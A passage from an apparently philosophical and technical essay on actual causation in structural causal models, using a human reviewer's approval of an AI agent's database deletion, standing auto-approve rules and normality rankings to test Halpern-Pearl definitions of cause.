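The approval-first and rule-first models are both conservative extensions of the plain model, since E is still 1 exactly when H or R is 1. The full-mechanism model is in turn a conservative extension of both. If we fix H, R and B, at least one of A and C is 1 exactly when H is 1, so E = A or B or C gives the same result as the approval-first model's equation, E = H or B. The comparison with the rule-first model works the same way.

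The owner's lawyer could therefore start with the plain model and add B, so that the approval becomes a cause and the rule stops being one. The reviewer's lawyer could then add A and C. Neither addition would contradict any relation already in the model. The rule would become a cause again, but the approval would remain one.

### Endless alternation under the 2005 definition

Worse, the 2005 definition allows the reviewer's lawyer to add a variable so that the approval no longer counts as a cause, the owner's lawyer to add another so that it counts again, and so on forever. Halpern proves this in Theorem 6.1 of the 2018 paper by constructing an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the one before, in which the answer to "is this a cause?" alternates between no and yes.

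His construction uses abstract variables, but we can retell it with approvals. The first model has only H and E. In the actual context, both are 1, and the action would run whatever the reviewer did, so the approval is not a cause. The second model adds R, which is also 1, and makes E 0 only if H and R are both 0. This is the plain model again. The 2005 definition lets us imagine R = 0, and then the action depends on the approval, so the approval is a cause.

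The next variable, Y, neutralises R. Suppose a second server keeps a copy of the rule, so that Y = R. If nobody approves, the action runs when at least one of R and Y is 1. If somebody approves, a consistency check blocks the action when R and Y differ. Unless we intervene on Y, it equals R, so adding it doesn't change the relations among H, R and E.

But the approval now fails the 2005 test, which requires that the action still run when we set R = 0, keep H = 1 and return Y to its actual value of 1. R and Y then differ, so the action doesn't run. Adding another variable like R makes the approval a cause again, and then adding another copy like Y makes it fail the test again.

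Halpern finds the theorem "disconcerting" but doesn't think it is a practical problem. He says that a child who learns that the rock has to hit the bottle should change some causal judgments, and that very few of the features we might discover later would matter except in highly abnormal circumstances. He also shows that the alternation stops if the model treats such circumstances as abnormal. This is a fair answer for someone trying to understand why a bottle broke, but it is less reassuring when two lawyers are paid to look for the few variables that would help their side.

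### Why a cause remains a cause under the modified definition

The theorem depends on witnesses in which variables take values they never actually had, such as R = 0. The modified definition rules out such witnesses, and a short derivation shows that the alternation then cannot happen for a single event.

Suppose X = x is a cause of φ in (M, u) under the modified definition, with a witness that freezes the variables W at their actual values w:

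(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ

Let M′ be any conservative extension of M. In M′, X = x and φ are still true and the variables in W still have the values w, because these statements mention only old variables. For the same reason, (M′, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, so the old witness still works. AC3 also holds, because the only smaller set is the empty one, and freezing variables at their actual values never changes the outcome. So X = x is a cause in M′ too.

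The same argument fails for the 2005 definition because of its second clause. Each new variable is another one we might put back to its actual value, and putting Y back stops the approval from counting as a cause.

In a dispute, this gives an advantage to the party who wants a "yes". Once the approval is a cause by itself in some model, refining that model cannot stop it from being a cause. An opponent has to argue that the model was wrong or that one of its variables doesn't belong there. Refinement can still overturn a "no", however. The rule, for example, is not a cause in the approval-first model but becomes one in the full-mechanism model.

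An event that is only part of a cause can lose that status when a variable is added. In the plain model, the approval and the rule together form a cause, but adding B lets the approval pass AC2(a^m) by itself, so AC3 removes the rule. The argument above still shows that the pair passes AC2(a^m) in every conservative extension, so the pair or one of its members must still be a cause, and the lawyers cannot clear both the approval and the rule by extending the model in this way.

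They could still alternate on whether the approval is part of a cause. In the sequence with R and Y, the approval is not part of a cause at first, but becomes part of one when R is added. Once Y is added, setting R to 0 with H = 1 and Y frozen at 1 blocks the action, so the rule is a cause by itself and the approval is no longer part of one. Adding another variable like R makes the approval part of a cause again, and adding its copy reverses that. Halpern suggests that "part of a cause" is what people ordinarily mean by "cause". On that reading, the modified definition still permits endless alternation, at least without a ranking of what is normal.

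### Making any approval a cause

A modeller can still manufacture a cause despite the restriction to actual values. Suppose the reviewer approves the deletion, and a routine backup of an unrelated system runs that evening. Let E = 1 now mean that this backup runs. The backup doesn't depend on the approval, so in a sensible model the approval is not a cause of it.

We now add one variable, N = not H, and change the equation for E so that E = 0 whenever H and N are both 0. Otherwise E behaves as before. The extension is conservative because N is 1 whenever H is 0 unless someone intervenes on N, so no setting of the old variables can produce the exception.

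But the reviewer did approve, so the actual value of N is 0, and the modified definition lets us hold N at 0. If we then set H to 0, both variables are 0 and the backup doesn't run. The approval has therefore become a cause of the backup, and by the survival result no further conservative extension can undo this.

The construction works for any approval and any action that both occurred, even if they are otherwise unrelated, as long as the action doesn't influence the approval, directly or through other variables. If it did, making E depend on H would create a loop in the equations.

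N is a suspicious variable. If it only means "the reviewer did not approve", it restates H, and a situation where H and N are both 0 is a contradiction. N might instead be something separate, such as a warning light that comes on when an approval is missing. Then the new equation implies that the backup would fail if someone withheld the approval and also disconnected the light. An engineer could test this, and presumably the backup would run as usual. But observing the system in normal operation would never reveal the mistake, because the light always comes on when there is no approval.

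We can't reject N because of its form, since B has the same form. With the rule in place, R = 1, so the equation B = (not H) and R reduces to B = not H. In the approval-first model, E is 0 exactly when H and B are both 0. Replacing N with B gives the database case. The variable for Billy's rock works in much the same way, so a ban on such variables would take away the standard explanation of why Suzy broke the bottle. B differs from N because the system really has a timer that can fail to fire at 14:05. Philosophers have proposed rules for acceptable variables partly to capture such differences.

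Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on which variables the model uses. Halpern discusses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join up again, so the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if the model has one variable for which track the train takes, but it is a cause if the model has separate variables for "went left" and "went right". In the second model, we can hold "went left" at its actual value of 0 and leave the switch unflipped, so the train takes neither track and doesn't arrive.

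Both tracks are real, so nobody can dismiss these variables as invented. But the verdict seems wrong, and Halpern has to appeal to how abnormal the witness is to remove it. An approval that only decides which queue an action goes through has the same structure. The modified definition gives the better answer there only if the modeller represents the choice of queue with a single variable. If each queue has its own variable, the definition counts the approval as a cause of the action, even though it could never have stopped the action.

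### Leaving the rule out

A modeller can also change the verdict by removing a variable. The crudest way is to leave out the standing rule and write E = H, which makes the approval a but-for cause of the deletion. But this model is false about the database case, and the other side can refute it by leaving one test request unanswered.

A more careful modeller might keep the rule's effect but make the rule exogenous, treating it as background. The equation for E still depends on whether the rule applies, and in the actual context it does, so the deletion runs whatever the value of H. The approval is therefore not a cause. It can't be part of one either, because the only event that could complete the pair is the rule's applying, which is no longer a candidate cause, so the deletion has no cause among the permissions.

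This model, in which the rule is exogenous, makes no false prediction. The plain model is a conservative extension of it that adds R as an endogenous variable. The approval is not even part of a cause in the model with an exogenous rule, but it becomes part of a cause when we add R, and a cause when we then add B.

Calling the rule exogenous may be reasonable for someone who reviews individual clicks and can't change the settings. It is harder to justify for an auditor of the whole organisation, since somebody wrote the rule and could have written it differently. Halpern faces a similar choice in an example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood. Jack and Jill both stay at home in an overwhelmingly Republican district, and the Republican wins. Jack would have voted Republican and Jill Democrat. If the model fixes those preferences and varies only whether each of them votes, Jill's absence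 is a cause of the victory under the 2005 definition, but Jack's isn't.

Halpern thinks the result is sensible, but he calls making a variable exogenous "somewhat draconian" and asks how strong a preference must be before the modeller may do it. The same question applies to standing rules. It is easier to imagine a different setting for a rule that a user created last week with "Don't ask again" than for a policy that has governed every deletion for ten years, and there is no obvious point at which a rule becomes part of the background.

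Finally, a modeller can replace one variable with another. Hall also gives an example of this, retold here with two reviewers and two unrelated actions. The first reviewer's approval starts the first action, and the second reviewer's approval starts the second. Both approve. Now the modeller replaces the first reviewer's answer with X, which is 1 if the two reviewers gave the same answer and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, because the first answer can be worked out from X and the second answer. If approval is 1 and refusal is 0, the first action now runs exactly when X equals the second reviewer's answer. If X stays at 1 and the second reviewer's answer changes to 0, the first action doesn't run. In this model, the second reviewer's approval is therefore a but-for cause of the first action, even though the second reviewer had nothing to do with it.

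Hall calls the original version of this result "plainly silly" and says that insisting causal claims are relative to a model doesn't make it less so. Halpern disagrees. He imagines a pollster who can't reach one voter and instead asks a friend who knows only whether that voter and another have the same preference. The pollster then has to combine the friend's answer with the other voter's, so the other voter's answer does help determine what goes into the record. This defends the equations well, but it describes a system that gets its information differently. If the first reviewer's own click started the first action, Hall is right, and the model with X is a bad model of that system.

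## Choosing the values each variable can take

A rejection would have stopped the 14:03 deletion despite the standing rule, but the plain model has no value for one. We can include it without adding a variable by letting H take three values.

| Reviewer's answer | Rule covers the action | No rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Runs at 14:03 | Runs at 14:03 |
| No answer | Runs at 14:05 | Doesn't run |
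| Reject | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

The reviewer approved with the rule in place. Although setting H to "no answer" still leads to a deletion, setting it to "reject" prevents one without our having to hold any other variable fixed, so the approval is now a but-for cause. The rule is not a cause, as in the approval-first model.

Halpern and Hitchcock recommend a third value in a similar example from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. A sergeant and a major both order some soldiers to march, and they march. When orders conflict, the soldiers obey the higher rank. If the only values for each officer are ordering a march and saying nothing, orders never conflict, so the model can't represent this rule. Each officer's variable needs a third value, for some other order.

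The extra value also changes the approval's score on a measure of responsibility that Halpern proposed and that *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies to the forest fire. The score is 1 divided by the total number of events in the cause and frozen variables. The lightning and the match each score 1/2 if either is enough for the fire, and 1 if the fire needs both. The approval scores 1/2 in the plain model and 1 once H can equal "reject", although the reviewer did the same thing in both models.

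### Why new options can only add causes

The definition requires only that some alternative value of the candidate would have prevented the outcome, so more alternatives mean more chances of finding one. Suppose X = x is a cause in a model M, and the witness sets X to x′ while freezing W at w. Let M′ be the same model with extra values for X, and with equations that give the old results whenever X has an old value. Then x′ is still available and still prevents the outcome:

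(M′, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ

AC1 holds because the actual values haven't changed, and AC3 holds because X is a single variable. So giving a candidate cause new possible values can turn it from a non-cause into a cause but never the reverse. The same argument works for the 2001 and 2005 definitions. By contrast, Halpern showed that repeatedly adding variables can make the verdict under the 2005 definition alternate forever between cause and non-cause.

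The argument doesn't cover events that are only part of a cause, which is why the rule could stop being part of one. But the reviewer's lawyer can use the same method to make the rule count again, by giving R a third value for a deny rule that blocks the deletion even after an approval. Setting R to that value prevents the deletion, so the rule becomes a but-for cause too.

Halpern and Pearl extend their case of the two arsonists, where either match is enough, in the same way. Instead of dropping a match, each arsonist might feel guilty and call the fire department, which would save the forest whatever the other did. Under the modified definition, adding this option changes each match from part of a cause to a but-for cause. Halpern and Pearl were testing a stricter notion, *strong causation*, in which the cause must guarantee the outcome however we set the variables off its path. Under that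 notion, each match is a strong cause by itself in the original model, but neither is once the option is added. They found it strange that the mere possibility of a phone call could matter so much.

It seems less strange for the reviewer. Someone with a working "reject" button could have saved the database, and someone without one couldn't.

### Options the reviewer didn't have

The definition doesn't limit the options a modeller may add. *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, by the philosopher Jenn McDonald, gives the example of a car parked in a Seattle suburb in May 1932. Physically, the car could have travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan and exploded in time to kill the first Covid patient before the virus spread. If the model includes that option, the car's being parked was a direct cause of the pandemic. Including every physical possibility would make almost everything a direct cause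 of almost everything that happened later.

With an approval, the alternative can be more ordinary than a wormhole. Instead of approving, the reviewer could have walked over and unplugged some other server. If "unplugs the other server" is a value of H, the approval is a but-for cause of every job that ran on that server that evening.

One common principle prevents this. McDonald explains that modellers usually require a variable's values to exclude one another and to cover all the possibilities, though which possibilities those are is a further question. A reviewer could both approve the deletion and unplug the server, so the unplugging needs its own variable, and the approval then no longer counts as a cause of those jobs. Approving and rejecting exclude each other because the prompt takes only one answer. The second requirement counts against the plain model if the prompt had a reject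 button, because "approve" and "no answer" leave out rejection.

Now suppose the prompt had only an "approve" button, so the reviewer could click it or let the timer run. Including a "reject" value that stops the deletion would be an error, because no click could have had that effect. The reviewer might have typed "don't do this" into the chat. The modeller can include that as a value, but must then find out how the agent would have responded. If the deletion would have run anyway, adding the value doesn't change the verdict. Including an unavailable option causes a problem only when an equation gives it an effect it wouldn't have had, and an engineer can often test that.

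Lack of time is similar. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take control after an alert, so the car steers into a safety fence instead, injuring him. Bob says he would have found a way round if the car had alerted him. A modeller can include the alert as an option, but if Bob could not have taken over in time, the equations must have the alert lead to a crash.

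In the database case, suppose rejecting a deletion requires a written explanation that takes three minutes. A reviewer who started at 14:03 would finish at 14:06, too late to stop the rule. H's range can include "starts a rejection", but starting one doesn't prevent the deletion, so the approval is again only part of a cause. If rejecting takes one click, a reviewer who had time to approve also had time to reject. The reviewer may not have had time to read the command first, which is a good excuse but doesn't change the causal verdict.

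### "It ran" and "it ran at 14:03"

We can also change the values the outcome can take. Let H go back to two values, and let E have three: no deletion, deletion at 14:03 and deletion at 14:05. Without the approval, the deletion would have run at 14:05, so the approval is a but-for cause of "the deletion ran at 14:03". The rule isn't part of any cause of that. "The deletion ran" is true at either time, so the approval is still only part of a cause of it.

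Halpern and Pearl use the same device on an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain in April kept a forest from burning in May, and it burned in June instead. Without the rain there would have been no June fire, but Bennett thought no theory should persuade us that delaying a fire "for a month (or indeed a minute)" is causing one. Halpern and Pearl give the fire variable three values: no fire, a fire in May, and a fire in June. In this model, the rain caused the June fire but did not cause there to be a fire. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* rejects their definitions but accepts this conclusion.

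The approval is more plausibly a cause of the deletion itself than the rain is of there being a fire. Without the storms there would have been no fire, so the rain isn't even part of a cause of there being one. But the deletion would still have happened without the rule, because the approval was enough.

A cause of "the deletion ran at 14:03" isn't necessarily a cause of "the deletion ran", even though the first statement implies the second. Halpern and Pearl describe a patient who is treated by his doctor on Monday and would otherwise have been treated by another doctor on Tuesday. The Monday treatment is a cause of his being well on both Tuesday and Wednesday mornings. Being well implies being alive, but the treatment isn't a cause of his being alive, because his illness wasn't fatal.

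Whether two minutes matter depends on the harm. If the owner's complaint is that the next day's invoices can't go out, a deletion at 14:05 would have been just as bad. But if a backup was due at 14:04, the earlier deletion destroyed records that would otherwise have been backed up. The approval is then a but-for cause of losing those records, and the claim doesn't need to mention the time of the deletion.

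An outcome's values can also state the cause we are trying to find. For Suzy and Billy's bottle, Halpern and Pearl consider using one value for shattering caused by Suzy's rock and another for shattering caused by Billy's. This gives the right verdict, but they say it "borders on cheating", because someone has to identify the cause before choosing the value. The value "deleted because of the approval" has the same problem. A timestamp avoids it because we can read the time without knowing what caused the deletion.

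A model can also represent time with a separate variable for each moment. Halpern and Hitchcock recommend this for the example of a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a fire in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. If one variable represents fire in both months, the camping depends on the fire and vice versa, so the equations contain a loop. Using separate fire variables for May and June removes the loop.

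If we treat the deletion this way, the variable for "runs at 14:05" is B in the approval-first model, where the approval is a cause of the deletion running at all. So the approval is part of a cause if the times are values of one variable, but a cause if they are split into two variables, even though both models describe the same two-minute timer.

### How finely to describe an event

Philosophers have treated this as a question about what events are. Suppose a homeowner opens a stuck door with a hard push. As Halpern and Hitchcock explain, Donald Davidson thought there was one event, which we can describe as a push or as a hard push. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis thought there were several events, so we have to ask which of them caused the door to open.

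Halpern and Hitchcock call these "pseudoproblems" and choose values according to what the model has to predict. If we only need to know whether the door opens, two values are enough, one for a hard push and one for no push. If any push also sets off an alarm, we need a third value for a gentle push. By this standard, H should distinguish rejection from silence, because they affect the deletion differently, but it can omit details that don't affect the deletion, such as which finger the reviewer used.

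This advice is less helpful for outcomes, because almost every detail of an outcome depends on something. Suppose E records the time of the deletion to the millisecond. A colleague who delayed the click by a second by saying hello is a but-for cause of the deletion happening at exactly that moment. So is whatever slowed the network that afternoon. Both claims may be true, but if we treat a deletion at a different millisecond as a different deletion, the colleague becomes a cause of the deletion itself. Bennett's objection applies here too.

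The opposite mistake is to leave out the case where the event doesn't happen. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a man dies just before his 80th birthday. If the outcome variable records only whether he died then or went on living, it has no value for the case where he was never born, so the model can't count his birth as a cause of his death, which is what we want in this example. But an outcome variable whose only values are "14:03" and "14:05" has no value for a rejection, so we can't use it to determine whether the reviewer could have saved the database.

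### Splitting the approval

We can also divide the cause more finely. Halpern and Hitchcock say that one variable *refines* another if each old value corresponds to a set of new ones. Suppose an agent plans to delete a test database and a customer database, and the standing rule would run the whole plan at 14:05. We can split "approve" into approving the plan after reading it, approving it unread, and approving an edited version that spares the customer database. In this case, the reviewer approved the original plan unread, and the agent deleted both databases.

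| Alternative to "approved unread" | What happens instead | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Read and approved | Both deleted at 14:03 | Whether reading mattered if the answer stayed the same |
| Approved an edited plan | Only the test database deleted | Whether the reviewer could have limited the damage |
| No answer | Both deleted at 14:05 | Whether the plan needed the click |
| Rejected | Neither deleted | Whether the reviewer could have stopped the plan |

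By the ordinary definition, "approved unread" is a but-for cause of losing the customer database, because editing or rejecting the plan would have saved it. Reading the plan and then approving it would have changed nothing, yet calling "approved unread" a cause suggests that the failure to read was to blame. McDonald gives a similar example of a pigeon, Sophie, who pecks at red things and lives at a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. When she pecks at a scarlet chip, its being scarlet counts as a cause, although she would have pecked at a chip of any shade of red.

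A description can also be too general. Another of McDonald's pigeons, Alice, pecks only at scarlet things. Every red chip at the same factory happens to be scarlet, so a chip's being red counts as a cause of her pecking. "The reviewer approved" would be too general in the same way if the software accepted approvals only from administrators and every reviewer on the rota happened to be an administrator.

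The table's first row doesn't show what the reviewer would have answered after reading the plan, which the owner probably wants to know. To represent this, we need one variable for whether the reviewer reads the plan and another for the answer, which depends on the first. If this reviewer would have rejected the plan after reading it, the failure to read is a but-for cause of the loss.

### Naming the alternative

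Since each row of the table tests a different claim, we can avoid some confusion by saying which alternative we mean. Beckers and colleagues define a *contrastive* cause, in which X = x rather than X = x′ causes φ rather than φ′. AC1 and a minimality condition still apply, but the main requirement is that, for some variables W frozen at their actual values w:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]φ′

Here φ′ must be incompatible with φ. The person making the claim has to specify x′, whereas the ordinary definition lets the modeller search the variable's whole range for a value that works. An event is a cause in the ordinary sense exactly when at least one such contrast exists. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) accordingly treats the ordinary AC2 as already contrastive. Some philosophers go further and hold that causation itself is relative to a set of alternatives. McDonald cites Schaffer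 and Hitchcock for views of this kind.

In the 14:03 case, approving rather than rejecting caused the deletion to run rather than not run. Approving rather than giving no answer didn't cause that, but it did cause the deletion to run at 14:03 rather than 14:05. Adding more options to H wouldn't change these answers, because each claim already names the alternative. As Hitchcock pointed out to Halpern and Pearl, naming an alternative also implies that the variable can take that value. Someone who thinks the reviewer had no way to reject the deletion can therefore dispute whether rejection is a possible value of H.

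"Rather than" can still be ambiguous. Halpern and Pearl discuss the sentence "Susan's running rather than walking to music class caused her fall." It could mean that she wouldn't have fallen if she had walked, or that walking would also have made her fall, but she actually ran. The contrastive definition captures the first meaning, and anyone who says that a reviewer "approved rather than rejected" a deletion should make clear that they intend that meaning.

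Once the two lawyers state their contrasts, both can be right. The owner's lawyer says that approving rather than rejecting caused the deletion, and the reviewer's lawyer says that approving rather than staying silent did not. They still have to argue about which comparison matters for control. The comparison with rejection seems better, because controlling an action presumably includes being able to stop it. But if the reviewer had ignored the prompt and the rule had run the deletion at 14:05, staying silent rather than rejecting would also have been a but-for cause. On this comparison, the reviewer who clicked "approve" had no more control over whether the database survived than one who never answered.

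## Ranking what is normal

A reviewer who ignores a prompt and a reviewer who approves it could both have saved the database by rejecting the deletion. Whether we call either of them a cause may depend on what we expected them to do. A causal model's equations specify what would have happened if someone had acted differently, but not whether acting differently would have been routine, forbidden or bizarre.

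Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, argue that equations alone can't settle actual causation. Their main evidence is that two stories can have the same equations and still seem to need different answers. In one story, either lightning or a match is enough to start a forest fire. In the other, a bodyguard adds an antidote to unpoisoned coffee. It seems reasonable to call the match a cause of the fire, but most people won't call the antidote a cause of the victim's survival. A definition that uses only the equations has to treat the match and the antidote alike.

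The same problem arises when someone credits a safeguard even though no harmful action was coming. Suppose an agent works on a database and never proposes deleting it, while a filter that blocks deletions is running. Let P = 1 if the agent proposes a deletion, F = 1 if the filter is on and S = 1 if the database survives. Then S = (not P) or F. This is the plain model with new labels, so under the modified definition the filter is part of a cause of the database's survival, and its vendor could claim the same for every database that no agent has tried to delete.

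In Halpern and Hitchcock's other example, two bodyguards want to look like heroes. One puts an antidote in the drink, and the other adds poison only once the antidote is there. Similarly, suppose a security team plants a deletion command as a test, but only after checking that the filter is on. The filter blocks the command. If we hold the planted command fixed and turn off the filter, the database is lost, so the filter is a cause of its survival. But if the filter had been off, the team would not have planted the command. This case has the same equations as the one with the backup reviewer, who steps in only when the first reviewer gives no answer. There it seemed right to call the first approval a cause.

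### Comparing situations

Halpern and Hitchcock's solution starts from an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. When people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change something exceptional rather than something routine. In his 2008 paper, Halpern gives the example of someone who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00. One day the traffic is terrible and they get home at 6:10. We blame the traffic, although leaving at 5:20 would also have got them home on time.

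To represent this, the modeller adds a *normality ranking*. A situation is any assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, even one that violates the equations. We write s ⪰ t if situation s is at least as normal as t. Every situation is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ t and t ⪰ r, then s ⪰ r. The modeller may leave some pairs unranked, which isn't the same as ranking them equally.

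The test for a cause then has an additional requirement. Let s_u be what actually happened in context u, and let s_{X←x′, W←w, u} be the witness situation, where we have changed the candidate cause and frozen W. AC2(a^m) must hold with a witness for which:

s_{X←x′, W←w, u} ⪰ s_u

The situation in which the outcome fails to occur must be at least as normal as what happened. The ranking only determines which witnesses count. It doesn't change any equation or what an intervention would do. Rosenberg and Glymour point out that when Halpern adds this requirement to the modified definition in his 2016 book, he doesn't make clear whether frozen variables must still keep their actual values. They assume that these variables must, and the examples below use the same assumption.

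"Normal" can mean frequent, permitted by a moral rule, a law or an institution's policy, or consistent with how a machine is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock let the modeller use any of these meanings. As a rough guide, one situation is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none have less typical ones. If each situation is more typical in some respect, the modeller should leave them unranked unless there is a reason to give one respect more weight.

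In the coffee story, both poison and antidote are untypical. The actual situation has an antidote but no poison, while the witness has poison but no antidote. Each is more typical than the other in one respect, so the two are unranked and the antidote is no longer part of a cause. The absence of poison needed the same witness, so it is no longer part of a cause either, but Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive.

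Suppose the agent rarely proposes deletions and the filter is normally on. The witness, in which the agent proposes a deletion and the filter is off, is then less normal than what happened in both respects, so the filter is not part of a cause. If instead the agent proposes deletions most days and someone installed the filter only this morning, the witness is more normal than what happened, and the filter is part of a cause again, although it still hasn't blocked anything. Halpern similarly wonders whether we would judge the antidote differently if poisoning were common.

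Adding a variable for "the filter blocked a deletion" gives a better answer here, because that answer doesn't depend on how often agents propose deletions. Halpern prefers the equivalent variable for the antidote. But he has no proof that added variables can always replace a ranking, and he thinks there may be cases where they can't.

### A reviewer who approves 98 requests in 100

The ranking can matter even in the simplest approval case. Suppose only the reviewer's approval can start an action, so E = H, where H = 0 means the reviewer rejects it. The reviewer approves, and the action runs. Without a ranking, the approval is a but-for cause. The only witness is the situation where the reviewer rejects the action and it doesn't run, so once we add a ranking, the verdict depends entirely on how we rank that situation against what happened.

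| Rejection compared with approval | Invented reason for the ranking | Is the approval a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Less normal | The reviewer approved 98 of the last 100 requests | No |
| More normal | A written policy required rejection | Yes |
| Equally normal | The policy allowed either answer, and this reviewer gives each about half the time | Yes |
| Unranked | The modeller won't weigh the record against the policy | No |

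The first row is hard to accept, because nothing except the approval could have started the action. The last row may be more surprising. The definition requires the witness to be *at least as normal* as what happened, and an unranked witness fails that requirement. Leaving the two situations unranked therefore gives the reviewer's lawyer the same "no" as using the approval record, even though it sounds neutral.

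What is normal also depends on which decisions we count. Suppose that only 4 of the 100 requests were deletions and that both rejections were among them. Approval is normal for this reviewer overall, but for deletions it is no more common than rejection. If the action was a deletion and we count only deletions, the approval is a cause after all. We could also compare the reviewer with colleagues. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a debate among experimenters about whether people's causal judgments depend on what is typical for the individual or for the individual's group.

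Ranking by frequency also favours careless reviewers. The more automatically a reviewer approves requests, the less normal a rejection becomes, and the harder it is for any one approval to count as a cause. When users approve more than nine permission prompts in ten, as Anthropic reported, few ordinary approvals would count as causes. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised a similar problem with Halpern and Hitchcock, asking whether people could escape responsibility by building up a reputation for negligence, as with a neighbour who promises to water someone's flowers but is known to be unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbour is no less blameworthy, but that people would assign some of the causation to the homeowner for choosing that neighbour. By the same reasoning, an organisation that keeps a reviewer who approves everything may share causal responsibility for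 what the reviewer approves.

A policy is a better basis for the ranking, as long as we can tell whether someone broke it without first deciding what caused the harm. We can do that with "Reject any deletion without a current backup", but not with "Reviewers must not cause data loss", because we can't tell whether a reviewer broke that policy until we know whether the approval caused the loss.

### When nobody answers

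Now suppose the reviewer never answers, and the standing rule runs the deletion at 14:05. If J = 1 means that somebody rejects the deletion, then E = R and (not J). Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a story with the same equation, in which some flowers die because a neighbour doesn't water them during hot weather. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been cool or the neighbour had watered them, so the heat and the failure to water are both but-for causes.

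Philosophers agree about these facts but disagree about whether the failure to water caused the flowers to die. Halpern and Hitchcock show that each position corresponds to a way of ranking the situations or grading the causes. In the database case, the positions are:

- **Failures to act are never causes.** Doing nothing is always more normal than acting, so the rule caused the deletion and the reviewer's silence didn't.
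- **Failures to act are always causes.** A rejection is about as normal as the absence of the rule, so the rule and the silence are equally good causes.
- **Failures to act are lesser causes.** A rejection is normal enough for the silence to qualify, but the absence of the rule is more normal still.
- **It depends on what the person was supposed to do.** The silence is a cause if the reviewer was on duty and had to answer, but not if the reviewer was on leave.

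If failures to act are always causes, then every neighbour who could have watered the flowers caused them to die, including those nobody asked. Every employee with a "reject" button would also have caused the deletion. The last position seems best for control claims because it separates the reviewer on duty from everyone else who had access.

### Routine acts and graded causation

Under the normality requirement, acts that people perform routinely and properly tend not to count as causes. Rosenberg and Glymour give Halpern's example of a gardener who waters her plants. Neglecting them would be less normal, so her watering doesn't count as a cause of their survival. An anonymous referee raised the same worry about Halpern and Hitchcock's account.

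A reviewer who reads a harmless request and approves it, as the policy requires, is in the gardener's position, so the approval doesn't count as a cause of the action. To show that its reviewers cause what its agents do, an organisation would have to look for approvals that broke its own rules.

Halpern and Hitchcock cite a partial defence from Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who suggest that judgments of actual causation help us find the right thing to correct. If a reviewer followed the policy and the result was bad, it probably makes more sense to change the policy than the reviewer. But this supports ranking by policy, not frequency, because an organisation should want to correct a reviewer who approves everything unread, however long the habit has lasted.

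The more general reply is *graded causation*, which drops the requirement that the witness be at least as normal as what happened. For each candidate cause, we find a best witness, one that no other witness for that candidate exceeds in normality, and then compare the candidates by their best witnesses. It is more normal for a gardener not to water her plants than for the sun not to shine, so the watering is a better cause of the plants' survival than the sunlight. The same reasoning explains why we blame a forest fire on a match and not on the oxygen in the air. If a fire started in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, Halpern and Hitchcock expect us to consider the oxygen a cause as well.

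Ranking what is normal helps with the case of a routine approval. Suppose the action needs both an approval and a working server. Rejections are rare, but server failures are rarer, so the approval is a better cause than the working server. Now suppose the action also needs access to a database, which the agent normally lacks, and an administrator granted that access this morning. Lacking access would have been more normal than a rejection, so granting the access was a better cause than approving the action.

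As Rosenberg and Glymour observe, ranking by normality compares the candidate causes with each other, whereas the modified definition tests each one separately. In a dispute, the reviewer's lawyer can therefore make the approval look less important by finding a more unusual event that was also necessary for the action, without disputing anything the reviewer did.

### Rankings and added variables

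Under the 2005 definition, a verdict can keep switching between "yes" and "no" indefinitely as more variables are added. Halpern shows that a normality ranking can prevent this if it satisfies two assumptions. One is that the larger model keeps the smaller model's comparisons. If we change only old variables, the resulting situation is at least as normal as the actual one in the larger model if and only if the same was true in the smaller model.

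The other assumption is that the larger model *respects the equations* for every new variable. A model respects the equations for a variable V in context u if no situation in which V departs from the value its equation gives in u is at least as normal as what happened. For all such situations s:

s ⋡ s_u

With both assumptions, Halpern proves three results about conservative extensions, using the 2005 definition with the normality requirement added:

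- **Theorem 6.3:** If a set of events isn't a cause in the smaller model, it isn't a cause in the larger one either, unless some smaller part of the set was already a cause in the smaller model.
- **Corollary 6.4:** A single event that isn't a cause can't become one.
- **Corollary 6.5:** Take three models, each extending the one before. If a set of events is a cause in the first and last models, it is also a cause in the middle one. The verdict therefore can't go from "yes" to "no" and back to "yes".

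Adding variables to the model can still change a set of two events from not being a cause to being one, and back again. In Halpern's example, two scanners record a vote. The two scans together become a cause when he adds one variable and stop being a cause when he adds another.

The sequence of approval models shows why verdicts about single events are stable. The approval became a cause when the modeller added the standing rule R and imagined it absent. In the actual context R is 1, so a situation with R = 0 violates R's equation. If the model respects that equation, this situation doesn't count as a witness, and the approval never becomes a cause.

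Halpern acknowledges that respecting the equations is a strong assumption. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks, the equations for that context make both throws happen, but it would not be very abnormal for the two children not to throw. To respect the equation for R, we have to treat it as normal for the rule to be in force. Halpern thinks assumptions like this are often reasonable, because the variables we don't mention usually have the values we expect. That is plausible for a rule that has covered every deletion for ten years, but less so for one that a user created yesterday.

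### When the click really came first

Halpern's results are about the 2005 definition. Under the modified definition, the same assumptions have an unwelcome effect on the approval-first model. That model adds B, the deletion that the rule alone would have triggered at 14:05. Its equations are B = ((not H) and R) and E = (H or B). The actual values of (H, R, B, E) were (1, 1, 0, 1).

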